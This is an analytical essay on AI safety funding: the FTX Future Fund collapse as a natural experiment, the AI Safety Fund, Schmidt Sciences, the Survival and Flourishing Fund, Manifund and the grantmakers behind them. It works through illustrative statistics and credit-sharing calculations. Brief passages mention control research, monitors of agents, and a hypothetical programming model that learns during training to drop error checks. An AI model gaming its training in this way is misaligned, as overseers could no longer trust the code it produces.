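A comparison of everyone who had an FTX grant with everyone who didn't would be skewed by selection, because the Future Fund picked people who seemed promising.

A better comparison is between grantees who were paid before November 2022 and those who were not. The fund had chosen both groups, and whether someone had been paid depended partly on paperwork and the academic calendar. Kettnaker might have had a much better chance of finishing his doctorate if the fund had paid him in September.

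The open call provides another useful group. The first reviewers gave at least six points out of ten to 20% of the applications, or about 340. The fund accepted 18% of those, or about 61, and the other 279 or so failed. If AI made up the same share of the failed applications as of the successful ones, about 60 of the failed ones were about AI.

Suppose someone found out how many people in each group were still working on AI safety two years later, and the answers were 70% of paid grantees, 50% of unpaid grantees and 40% of the strong applicants whom the fund had rejected. These figures are made up, but they show how the comparison would work:

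effect of the money = 70% − 50% = 20 percentage points

effect of selection = 50% − 40% = 10 percentage points

Neither the unpaid grantees nor the rejected applicants received money from the fund, so the difference between their outcomes would reflect the fund's judgment in choosing whom to support. But a person who leaves a job for a grant that never arrives may be worse off than someone who was never offered one. In that case, comparing paid with unpaid grantees would overstate the effect of the money, and comparing unpaid grantees with rejected applicants would understate the effect of the fund's judgment.

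The fund also ran a small experiment. Besides the regrantors, it recruited more than 50 "grant recommenders", who could suggest projects but had no budgets. Beckstead and colleagues say they "in part randomized" who joined which programme. If researchers who already knew a regrantor later did more safety work than those who already knew a recommender, the budgets would be a likely cause. This comparison could be more informative than the bankruptcy, because most of the AI grants came from regrantors and the fund assigned some of the roles at random.

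The effect would be hard to detect, though. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, and the fund deferred somewhat to the recommenders' suggestions, so the two groups of researchers may have received fairly similar amounts of money.

### What each account predicts

If researchers depended on the grants, those who were not paid should have done clearly worse. If growth came mainly from the researchers' own interest and earlier results, losing the grants should have delayed them slightly and changed little else.

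| Outcome | Dependence on funding | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | More unpaid groups close, and more unpaid researchers leave the field | Paid and unpaid grantees stay at similar rates |
| Staff | Unpaid groups hire fewer people in 2023 and stay smaller | Unpaid groups hire later but catch up |
| Papers | A gap opens in 2023 and 2024, when the missing projects would have finished | The same papers appear, perhaps a few months late |
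| Topic | Unpaid researchers switch to subjects that other funders or employers want | They continue with the same subject somewhere else |

ARC survived the collapse, but it had other donors. An organisation that loses one philanthropist and finds another did not need that particular funder, but it may still have needed philanthropy. Work that continued with money from a university or company, or without any funding, would be better evidence of momentum.

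Changes of topic are also easy to mistake for effects of the collapse. During 2023 Redwood moved away from interpretability and towards control. Its researchers had been disappointed by how much of a model's behaviour their explanations left out, and this is a more likely reason for the move than the missing grant.

### Why the experiment works badly

Replacement money makes the comparison misleading as well as less precise. If one group of researchers lost $1 million from FTX, and Open Philanthropy replaced half of it with money taken from a similar group that never had FTX funding, both groups would be $500,000 worse off. Comparing them would suggest that the collapse had no effect, although together they had lost $1 million.

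For this reason, grantees of Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund are not an unaffected comparison group. Open Philanthropy's higher bar applied to them too. The Long-Term Future Fund also received about $750,000 from FTX through Effective Ventures, the charity it belonged to. According to a discussion under one of habryka's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, FTX gave Effective Ventures $22.54 million in 2022, which the charity agreed to return.

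Some grantees who had been paid returned the money, while others had to keep it in reserve or hire a lawyer. Habryka spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers. Comparing paid and unpaid grantees would therefore probably understate the value of a secure grant, because many of the paid grantees did not have secure money either.

A more basic problem is that few of the grants were for evaluations or interpretability. None of the AI projects in the fund's June update was clearly about reverse-engineering a model or testing it for dangerous abilities. They included $1.5 million for Lionel Levine at Cornell to work on alignment theory, up to $490,000 for a summer course on machine learning and safety, and several grants for individuals to research AI safety. The closest was a competition, with $50,000 in prizes, to work out whether a neural network would suddenly change its behaviour under some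 unknown condition. ARC's grant is also relevant because ARC was building an evaluations team, but ARC returned the money and could have spent it on other research.

A small number of cases can easily produce a large difference by chance. Suppose a search turned up eight interpretability grantees, four paid and four unpaid, and that three of the paid ones but only one of the unpaid ones were still publishing on the subject in 2024. This looks like strong evidence that the money mattered. But if the same four people would have continued whatever happened, there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight got paid, and in 17 of them at least three of the people who continued are in the paid group. Luck alone would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to funding

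17 ÷ 70 ≈ 24% of the time.

Finally, OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 19 days after the bankruptcy, so any change in the number of papers or jobs from 2022 to 2023 could be due to the AI boom that followed instead of the lost money. Comparing paid and unpaid grantees avoids some of this problem, because both groups lived through the boom. But the boom also created jobs for people who had just lost a grant. Without those jobs, more of them might have left the field, so the collapse probably shows a smaller effect than a similar loss would have had in 2019.

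### What can still be learned

The loss was large for the whole field. If the Future Fund had kept giving to AI safety at the same pace, it would have committed about $64 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. Yet evaluations and interpretability grew quickly that year, so neither area depended on the Future Fund for growth. Other donors were still paying for some of the work, so this does not show that either area could have grown without philanthropy.

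The cases also suggest that losing a grant matters most to people who have no other funding. ARC had other donors and Redwood already had a large grant, while Kettnaker had only a few months to find a replacement. But Kettnaker's subject was philosophy, and Howcroft was writing about people the collapse had hurt, so the story may have left out many students who quickly found another scholarship.

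Beckstead and colleagues expected that other funders would have paid for most of the best projects their own staff chose, and that they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects regrantors found. If they were right, people with regrants should have had more trouble finding new money after the collapse than people whose projects the staff had chosen. The fund's staff had made only one AI grant by June, so a test would have to include grants in other fields, such as biosecurity.

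The open call also offers some evidence about whether money can create new projects. The fund had hoped to attract founders from outside its usual circles, but fewer of them started projects than it expected. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job to develop an idea, so a longer call might have worked better.

Answering these questions properly would require records that outsiders don't have:

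- The date and amount of every payment. The estate's lawyers should have most of this, since they compiled the list of 1,200 donations.
- The open call's applications and reviewers' scores, including those of people who were rejected.
- The list of regrantors and recommenders, with a note of which roles the fund had assigned by chance.
- Applications for emergency money to Open Philanthropy and other funders, with their decisions.

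A simpler study is possible without any of these. Archived copies of the Future Fund's website still list many grants by name, and most researchers' later jobs and papers are public. Someone could contact the AI grantees, ask when they were paid, and look up what each worked on in the following two years. This could show whether losing a grant drove many people out of AI safety, but it would not give a reliable estimate for interpretability or evaluations.

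## The AI Safety Fund, Schmidt Sciences and smaller funders

Several new funders, all much smaller than Open Philanthropy, began supporting AI safety after the FTX Future Fund closed in 2022. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies helped finance, mostly supported tests of dangerous capabilities. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, paid for university research, and Manifund gave individuals budgets to award as they liked. Researchers had more places to apply, but most of these funders' money went to kinds of research that larger funders already supported.

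### The companies' fund

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for outside research. The four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, earlier that year. Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and two foundations, Packard and Patrick J. McGovern, also contributed. According to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the main purpose was to develop new evaluations and red-teaming methods. The companies also saw the fund as a way to keep a promise they had made at the White House to help outsiders find and report flaws in their models.

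The announcement doesn't list how much each donor gave. The fund later reported its size as $12 million, so the companies gave at most $3 million each on average.

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first. For the first round, in April 2024, it invited selected researchers instead of holding an open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the researchers could study only models that companies had already released. Twelve recipients shared $4 million.

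The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, completed in early 2025. Its 322 questions, some with photographs or microscope images, are about solving practical problems in virus research. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons but withheld them pending a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

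Meridian opened the second round to everyone and issued three calls for proposals:

- **Biosecurity, November 2024.** The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) sought tests of whether a model could help someone obtain a dangerous pathogen or hide their work from a laboratory's checks. It also covered ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.
- **Cybersecurity, November 2024.** The AI Safety Fund wanted realistic tests of hacking and "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI model's help with people who don't.
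- **AI agents and synthetic media, December 2024.** The AI Safety Fund asked for ways to verify an agent's identity, oversee what it does, and check whether marks that identify AI-made images or text are hard to remove.

Projects could last at most a year. The limit was $600,000 for the first two calls and $500,000 for the third.

Applications closed in January 2025, but the winners did not receive their awards until November. Meridian had announced in June that it was closing, and the Forum had taken over the fund. Ten months is a long time for research on the most advanced models, since OpenAI alone released o3 and GPT-5 in that period.

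The fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals. They received over $5.2 million, or about $473,000 each on average. The project titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* suggest the following division:

| Topic | Grantees |
|---|---|
| Tests of biological capabilities | Faculty AI, FutureHouse, SecureBio |
| Tests of hacking, alone or with human users | Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights, University of Illinois |
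| Overseeing agents, or how groups of agents behave | Apollo Research, Institute for Decentralized AI, University of Toronto |
| How well safety measures hold up against attackers | FAR.AI |
| Using AI to detect biological threats | California Institute of Technology |

None of the 11 projects is clearly about interpretability. Apollo's grant was for "black box" monitors, which watch what an agent does without looking at its internal computations.

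### Whether the companies steered the research

The fund's topics suited the companies. The Forum has workstreams on biological and cyber risks, and its members had promised in their safety policies to test for both, so outside researchers were building tests that the companies would otherwise have had to pay for themselves. Meridian said at the launch that it would draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies, and the fund's advisory committee included experts from AI companies.

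However, Open Philanthropy had chosen nearly the same topics without the companies' money. About 55% of the known benchmark grants from its 2023 call went to tests of hacking and biology, and six of the AI Safety Fund's 11 projects covered the same two subjects. At least three of the 11 institutions (Apollo, FutureHouse and the University of Illinois) had already received Open Philanthropy grants for evaluations, so any influence the companies had on these researchers was in a direction the researchers were already taking.

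The companies' interests are easier to see in the rule that researchers could study only released models. The rule had a practical basis, since Meridian could not give anyone access to an unreleased model. But the companies could have offered that access along with their money. Dangerous capabilities can also matter before release, since employees and internal agents may already be using the model.

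The fund had several safeguards. Meridian ran it independently, applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy, and half of the eight named donors were not AI companies. In all three calls, the fund also promised that criticism of its funders would not disqualify a proposal. SecureBio's test showed an OpenAI model beating virologists at a dangerous skill, which is a good sign that the fund did not insist on reassuring results.

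The promise to critics protected applicants but didn't affect which research questions the fund chose. For example, none of the three calls was about whether companies keep their own safety promises or whether competition makes them release models too early.

Meridian's closure then removed the most important safeguard. AI companies fund the Forum through fees, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board made up of employees of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum says that the 11 projects went through a "rigorous review process", but it doesn't say who reviewed them or whether Meridian had finished that work before it closed.

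The Forum's separate study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, compares how well two groups of novices carry out a laboratory procedure, one with an AI model and the other with only the internet. The Forum arranged a stronger safeguard for this study, under which outside experts in biosafety and national security will review the results and decide when to publish them. Few academic grants could pay for a laboratory study of this size, so the Forum's money probably added more here than it did when it funded another set of written questions.

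### Schmidt Sciences and the universities

Schmidt Sciences announced its AI safety programme in February 2025, with about $10 million for 27 projects, or roughly $370,000 each, somewhat less than the AI Safety Fund's average. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) describes the aim as developing the basic science behind methods for testing and evaluating large language models. This meant studying what makes a test trustworthy, whereas the AI Safety Fund mostly wanted tests of particular dangers.

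The foundation's case for funding academics is that companies do most of the safety research on the largest models but have weak commercial reasons to pay for basic science. The benefits may take years to appear, and competitors can use the results too. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* calls such research a "global public good", the standard economic argument for funding what markets neglect. The argument is stronger for studying how to measure deception than for writing another hacking test, which companies already want.

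Still, the programme was not fully independent of the companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New 10M AI Safety Science Program*, OpenAI provided access to its models and the Center for AI Safety provided computing power. Zico Kolter, one of the grantees, was on OpenAI's board. He was well known for his research on attacks against language models before he joined the board, which was good reason to fund him, but his dual role illustrates how few leading researchers had no ties to a company.

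Some grantees also had other philanthropic support. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, names two grantees at the University of Illinois. Open Philanthropy was already funding Kang's tests of hacking and gave him more money two months after Schmidt Sciences announced its programme. The Schmidt grant made Kang less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but it did not bring a new researcher into evaluations.

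Schmidt Sciences later joined the British government's Alignment Project and opened another, broader call of its own, with a deadline in May 2026. According to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, one aim was to explain why safety-trained models still pursue the wrong goals in unfamiliar situations, under pressure or in long conversations. *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* (Griffin, 2026) reports grants of up to $1 million for focused projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for large teams. The larger grants could support a university group for several years, which the first Schmidt awards and the AI Safety Fund's one-year grants were unlikely to do.

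### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an "S-Process", short for "Simulation Process", which lets several recommenders disagree and still produce one set of grants. It has no permanent committee that votes on each application. In the 2024 round, twelve recommenders helped distribute $19.86 million from Jaan Tallinn.

A simplified example with two applicants, two recommenders and made-up scores for each additional $100,000 shows how this works:

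| Recommender | Applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Ana | B | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | B | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Say that Ana and Ben have $200,000 each and take turns giving away $100,000.

1. Ana gives her first $100,000 to A, which she scores at 10.
2. Ben gives his to B, which he scores at 9.
3. B now has $100,000, so Ana compares a second grant to A (4) with a second grant to B (5). She chooses B.
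4. Ben compares a second grant to A (2) with a third grant to B (3), and also chooses B.

A ends up with $100,000 and B with $300,000. If Open Philanthropy had already given B $200,000, Ana would give all her money to A, and Ben would give $100,000 to each. B would still end up with $300,000, but A would now have $300,000 too. Open Philanthropy's grant to B would therefore have added $200,000 to A's budget and nothing to B's.

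This is complete crowding out for B. Someone who studied only B would conclude that Open Philanthropy's grant had no effect, even though it had paid for A's research. Real rounds are less mechanical because the recommenders discuss their scores between simulations and can change them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lets its donors see how giving particular recommenders more of the money would change the grants.

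The process also identifies what the fund would have supported with a larger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) lists these recommendations for other donors. Sharing them could increase the fund's influence over research it doesn't pay for, but it also makes other donors more likely to choose the same organisations.

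### Two other small funds

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants, mostly to individuals, are hard to study. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues) covers 11 months in which 25 grantees asked for anonymity and another 13 asked for no public report. These 38 people received about $1.3 million. A study of grantees' later careers would miss them, and they may differ from the rest. For instance, people who leave AI safety might be more likely to want no record of their grant.

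Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors but also has a fund that anyone can give to. To get a grant from that fund, a project must benefit from having many donors, as an evaluator that needs to look independent might. METR has received money from Longview's pooled funds. But in 2024 over half of the fund open to anyone went to civil society groups helping to draft rules for the EU's AI law, so it did little for evaluations or interpretability that year.

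### Manifund and the first grant to Timaeus

Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023, and its regrantors can fund someone they know within days. In 2025, 13 of them gave away $2 million.

Some very small regrants went to interpretability. In July 2023 Neuronpedia received $2,500, its first funding, when it was still planned as a game. Joseph Bloom, who had already been doing independent research for six months, received $25,000, which paid for six months of work. Their tools became widely used in research on sparse autoencoders. The grants came early and the recipients had little other support, so the $27,500 probably mattered, even though companies had started that line of research.

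Manifund also helped pay for a test of AI models' dangerous knowledge. In January 2024 the regrantor Dan Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a project that hired experts to write about 3,600 questions on weapons and hacking. The questions became the WMDP benchmark, which researchers use to check whether they have made a model forget dangerous information. Hendrycks co-wrote the WMDP paper, which came out about two months after the grant, so he was funding work he was already involved in. Ten months after the grant, the AI Safety Fund cited the benchmark in its biosecurity call for proposals.

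Manifund considers its first grant to Timaeus its greatest success. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,000 to help start this interpretability group. It took an unusual approach. Most interpretability researchers study a finished network, but Timaeus studies how a network changes during training. It uses singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, and in particular a number called the learning coefficient, λ. If V(ε) is the volume of parameter settings near a solution that raise the error by less than ε, then for small ε, and leaving out a correction that doesn't matter here,

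V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

In a network with one parameter, w, an extra error of w² stays below ε as long as w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the extra error is w⁴, the limits are −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. The second solution has a lower λ because w can move further from it without adding much error. Tracking λ during training can reveal stages in which a network reorganises how it solves a task. In February 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used this method to find such stages in small language models.

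This was a new direction for interpretability, and it was not already crowded with large companies. But the founders had published their plan in July 2023, before the regrants, so Manifund gave them money to form an organisation around an idea they already had.

Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund calculates that if its original grant to Timaeus had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. That would be more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total.

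The comparison with an investment is misleading because a grant is a cost and, unlike a share price, doesn't estimate what an organization is worth. Manifund's stake would look just as valuable by this method if Resolution spent $160 million and learned nothing.

A fairer calculation would be

credit = (1 − p) × s × V,

where p is the chance that Timaeus would have done equally well without the regrants, s is the share of Resolution's value that depends on Timaeus, and V is how much more good Resolution does than the next best use of the $160 million. Nobody knows these numbers. But suppose that p is 0.5, s is 0.1, and Resolution is worth 10% more than the alternative, so V is $16 million. Then

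credit = 0.5 × 0.1 × $16 million = $800,000.

This is over five times the original $143,000, an excellent result for a grant, but only about a tenth of Manifund's figure. Almost all of the difference comes from V, because the shares of credit are similar. Manifund's method implies that its regrantors deserve credit for nearly 5% of the $160 million, compared with 5% here.

Even 10% may be too much to attribute to Timaeus. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as support for an organisation led by Irving and doesn't mention Timaeus. Irving was experienced and well known, and could probably have raised a large sum without the merger.

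Manifund also chose Timaeus as an example after seeing how all its regrants had turned out. It argues that a few big successes can justify a whole programme, which is true if the successes are big enough and the programme caused them. To its credit, it publishes every regrant, so anyone can check the failures too. The first grant can reasonably be credited with helping Timaeus start earlier and survive its first months, but not with the existence of Resolution.

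### Size, dates and dependence on one donor

The funders differ enormously in size:

| Funder | Founded or first active in AI safety | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2015 | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2018 | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019 | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 2019 | $30 million | $100 million |
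| Schmidt Sciences | 2025 | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | 2023 | $6 million | $6 million |
| AI Safety Fund | 2023 | $5.2 million | At most $2.8 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017 | No recent total | $3 million |

These figures are rough. Several are estimates from public announcements, and some money may be counted twice because one funder gave it through another. Coefficient Giving's figure covers technical safety, security and training programmes, while some of the others also include policy. Manifund's total includes grants outside its regranting programme. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, focuses on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, so it is less relevant to interpretability.

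Coefficient Giving accounted for about 70% of the 2025 total in the table. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. The field therefore still depended on one donor, though the smaller funders may have helped individual applicants. A university researcher whom Open Philanthropy rejected could apply to Schmidt Sciences, and a newcomer who needed $25,000 could ask a regrantor.

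The money also came from fewer independent sources than the number of funders suggests. Tallinn provides nearly all the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money and contributed to the AI Safety Fund. Eric Schmidt supported the AI Safety Fund, Schmidt Sciences and FutureHouse. The Long-Term Future Fund relied on Open Philanthropy for much of its money in 2022.

Some of the donors also depend on the AI industry. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, and Manifund expects much more money from people who work at Anthropic and OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give about $250 million in 2026 to make society more resilient to AI. If these donors become as important as Coefficient Giving, researchers will depend less on one foundation and more on the financial success of the companies whose models they study.

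## Researchers who became grantmakers, and grantmakers who became researchers

The people who decided which AI safety research to fund often came from the groups doing that research, and some later went to work for those groups. This gave funders expert advice, but it makes it hard to tell whether funders shaped a research area or followed its researchers' lead. Chris Olah wrote the interpretability part of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals while working at Anthropic. By its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy had a former interpretability researcher on staff.

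### Ajeya Cotra's route to METR

Cotra joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 and wrote research reports there for six years before making her first grant. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she says the collapse of FTX led her to start making grants. Open Philanthropy issued an emergency call for people who had lost FTX grants, and she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, too quickly to look closely at any of them.

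In late 2023 she took over the technical safety grants, because everyone who had worked on them had left, some for FTX's foundation. She says most decisions between 2015 and 2022 depended on whether the applicant was "a cool researcher" who cared about AI safety. She thought this was reasonable, but she wanted to be able to explain how a particular interpretability project could lead to a useful technique, and how that technique would help prevent AI systems from taking over. She also wanted a good answer for anyone who said interpretability had achieved little in the previous four years.

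If Cotra is right about the earlier grants, researchers mostly chose the topics in those years, and the money mainly affected how many of them could do the work.

As head of the programme, she compromised by still relying on an applicant's record and motives for renewals and requests from people Open Philanthropy already knew, while putting most of her own thinking into the 2023 call for benchmarks. She describes it as by far the narrowest and most carefully justified technical call that Open Philanthropy had made. She accepts that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much research, across ten areas, with less effort. Evaluations therefore received $25 million partly because she wanted to understand a subject in depth before funding it.

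Cotra found the job lonely. Her manager, Holden Karnofsky, had left around the time she took over, and the remaining leaders didn't know enough about AI to argue with her about her plans. She took four months off from September 2024, returned as an adviser, and then joined METR after a work trial. According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, she now studies how people could lose control of advanced AI systems.

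She told 80,000 Hours that if she had left university in 2022 instead of 2016, she would probably have done the MATS fellowship and tried to join a research group. Philanthropists had helped create the jobs that drew researchers away from grantmaking. Berger of Coefficient Giving was sad to lose her, but thought it was a good sign that organisations such as METR could now offer this kind of work.

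Cotra also had ties to both funders and grantees. Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra* lists her as a board member while she was leading Open Philanthropy's technical grantmaking, and Redwood had received a lot of money from Open Philanthropy. Schmidt Sciences' *Ajeya Cotra* includes her among the people in its AI programme, but gives only her job at Open Philanthropy. Her husband, Paul Christiano, was formerly a technical adviser and board member at METR, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*.

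### Jake Mendel and the 2025 call

Jake Mendel joined Open Philanthropy in November 2024, after working on interpretability at Apollo Research (Open Philanthropy, *Jake Mendel*). Three months later he, Max Nadeau and Peter Favaloro published the large technical safety call for proposals and a guide to its 21 research areas, *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI safety* (2025). Nadeau had also done interpretability research.

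*Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) describes Mendel's first year in the job. In the comments, a fellow grantmaker wrote that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants for interpretability and theory. According to this colleague, Mendel had improved those parts of the call, suggested projects the colleague would not have thought of, and found it easier to defend unusual proposals.

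Open Philanthropy told Mendel that he was the only remaining candidate for the job. If his colleague is right, interpretability would have received less money in 2025 had Mendel stayed in research, even though the subject would have been just as promising. This is an effect of the funder's choices, but it depended on what Mendel had learned as a researcher.

The 2025 call gives mixed evidence on whether Mendel, a former interpretability researcher, favoured his old field. It gave interpretability plenty of space but little priority. It also included a request for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, and Mendel's former colleagues at Apollo had posted one in January. He may have been repeating his old group's views, or he may have known sparse autoencoders' faults well.

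A call can also influence people who never apply. *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals*, by a researcher on the team that became METR, attributes much of mechanistic interpretability's popularity to the project ideas and introductory material that Neel Nanda, Callum McDougall and others provided. The 2025 guide similarly offered about 100 example projects and links to hundreds of papers and posts. One reader of Mendel's post said they used the call to get people thinking about which experiments to do. If a newcomer did a project from the guide without a grant, it would look like momentum, even though a funder had published the idea. The funder's staff had taken many of their ideas from researchers.

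Mendel and Nadeau now also teach grantmaking at MATS. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, their fellows help lead grant investigations, pitch neglected topics to researchers, and may write part of a future call. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of MATS, therefore supports a programme whose fellows help it decide what to fund. Berger has disclosed that his wife works at MATS.

### Holden Karnofsky, METR and Anthropic

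Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, oversaw its grantmaking, and was an unpaid adviser to METR. *Holden Karnofsky*, published by METR, discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

He left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explained that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and that confusion about this was a significant problem. He thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. He stayed on its board for the time being.

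By then Karnofsky had spent more than a year helping to design and promote safety policies like Anthropic's, which increased demand for dangerous-capability evaluations without any grant from Open Philanthropy. A company that followed such a policy might have to pause if its protections weren't ready, so it isn't obvious which way his financial interest in Anthropic would have pushed him.

He may have had an even larger effect on the donors. A comment under his announcement, evidently by Dustin Moskovitz because it refers to "Cari and I", says that other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned areas such as AI. If so, much of the money for AI safety came about because two donors decided early on to listen to one person, who later helped develop the case for evaluations.

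### Dividing the credit for one grant

Mendel's post describes one funding decision in unusual detail. Jason Gross had asked him for $10,000 to cover the computing for an experiment. Over several conversations, Mendel encouraged him to be more ambitious, and then gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to start something in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should.

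They founded a company called Theorem, which joined the start-up programme Y Combinator and raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort. According to Mendel, the founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without his grant. He told this story to recruit grantmakers, and a high valuation doesn't show that Theorem has made AI safer. Still, the case illustrates how a grantmaker can change a project as well as fund it.

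Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Theorem is worth 10 points. Without Mendel, Open Philanthropy would have paid for the original experiment, worth 2 points. With his advice but no money from Open Philanthropy, the researchers would have found funding elsewhere and produced something worth 4. Assume that nothing would have been produced without the researchers, or if they had received neither advice nor money.

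The company would then lose 8 points of value without Mendel, 6 without Open Philanthropy's money, and all 10 without the researchers. Each figure is correct, but they total 24 points for a company worth 10, so adding up everyone's separate claims of credit would count much of the value more than once.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, avoids this. It imagines the researchers, Mendel and the money arriving in every possible order, credits each with the value added on arrival, and takes the average:

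| Order of arrival | Researchers | Mendel | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, Mendel, money | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Researchers, money, Mendel | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Mendel, researchers, money | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Mendel, money, researchers | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Money, researchers, Mendel | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Money, Mendel, researchers | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **4.3** | **3.3** | **2.3** |

The averages add up to 10, apart from rounding, but we still have to decide whether to assign Mendel's 3.3 points to funding or to the research community. Funding gets 57% of the credit if he counts as part of the funder, and 23% if he counts as a researcher who happened to be working in the funder's office.

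Mendel's share could reasonably be counted as either grantmaking or research. Open Philanthropy employed him to find and improve projects, and he could offer $1 million because of his job. But he could judge a technical plan because he had done research himself, some of it at Apollo, which Open Philanthropy had also funded. More accurate numbers would change the size of his share but wouldn't settle how to classify it.

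### Criticism from inside and outside

Cotra and Karnofsky both described problems from the inside. Outsiders have complained more about research that Open Philanthropy did not fund.

When the 2025 guide came out, a researcher who helped develop a training method called MONA objected that the guide contained very little on alignment itself, meaning how to build a system that does what its developers intend. Most of the guide's 21 areas were about testing models or doing basic science that might help later. The researcher wanted more work on helping people supervise AI systems during training, and on methods like MONA, which rewards a model for steps an overseer approves of instead of for their long-term results.

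For example, a programming model might learn to leave out error checks because its code runs faster without them. If the code failed later, people might blame bad luck and never notice what training had taught the model. An overseer who judged each step could prevent this.

The critic admitted that much of this research needs very capable models and a lot of computing power, so it suits AI companies better than universities. Another researcher doubted that outside funding would help at all, because companies would adopt such methods anyway if they made models more useful and probably ignore them if they didn't, but later conceded being at least partly wrong. Well-informed people disagreed about what belonged on the list, so the judgment of those who compiled it must have mattered a good deal.

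Another critic, who commented on Mendel's post after three calls with Coefficient Giving, thought the funder could support work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers understood them well enough. People who did understand them usually spoke to the funder only when they wanted money, which made open discussion difficult. The critic suggested letting these researchers make grants without leaving their jobs.

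That might broaden the funder's taste, but more people would then both do research and decide who gets money for it. Berger agrees that regranting can be valuable but doubts that moving grantmakers from his payroll to a grantee's necessarily saves much effort.

Some people who run older safety organisations also suspect that Open Philanthropy avoids applicants who might say something controversial. This complaint concerns policy and community work more than interpretability or evaluations.

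### Limited staff and unexplained refusals

Coefficient Giving's main reply is that it has too few grantmakers. Mendel wrote in November 2025 that when the team neglected a topic, it was often because nobody had time to think about it or knew enough to tell good proposals from bad. The team had three grant investigators and expected to give more than $140 million that year, or about $47 million per investigator. It was looking for people who could succeed as researchers, most of whom preferred to do research.

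This explains why the team covered few subjects, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism that its taste was narrow. With so few staff, each person's background matters more. Mendel's colleague said that new grantmakers open up new areas instead of just improving decisions in old ones, so hiring decisions partly determine which research gets support.

Open Philanthropy's staff have also said that outsiders cannot infer from a rejection why an application was turned down. A good application may suit another donor better or arrive when the team has other priorities, so a rejection does not necessarily reflect a hidden policy.

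Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy had originally planned to publish the grants it decided not to make, with its reasons. It gave up this and other kinds of openness, and the pressure to be careful grew as AI policy became more contentious and political opponents looked for ways to embarrass it. As a result, critics can't use the refusals as evidence that its taste was too narrow, and Open Philanthropy can't easily disprove the criticism.

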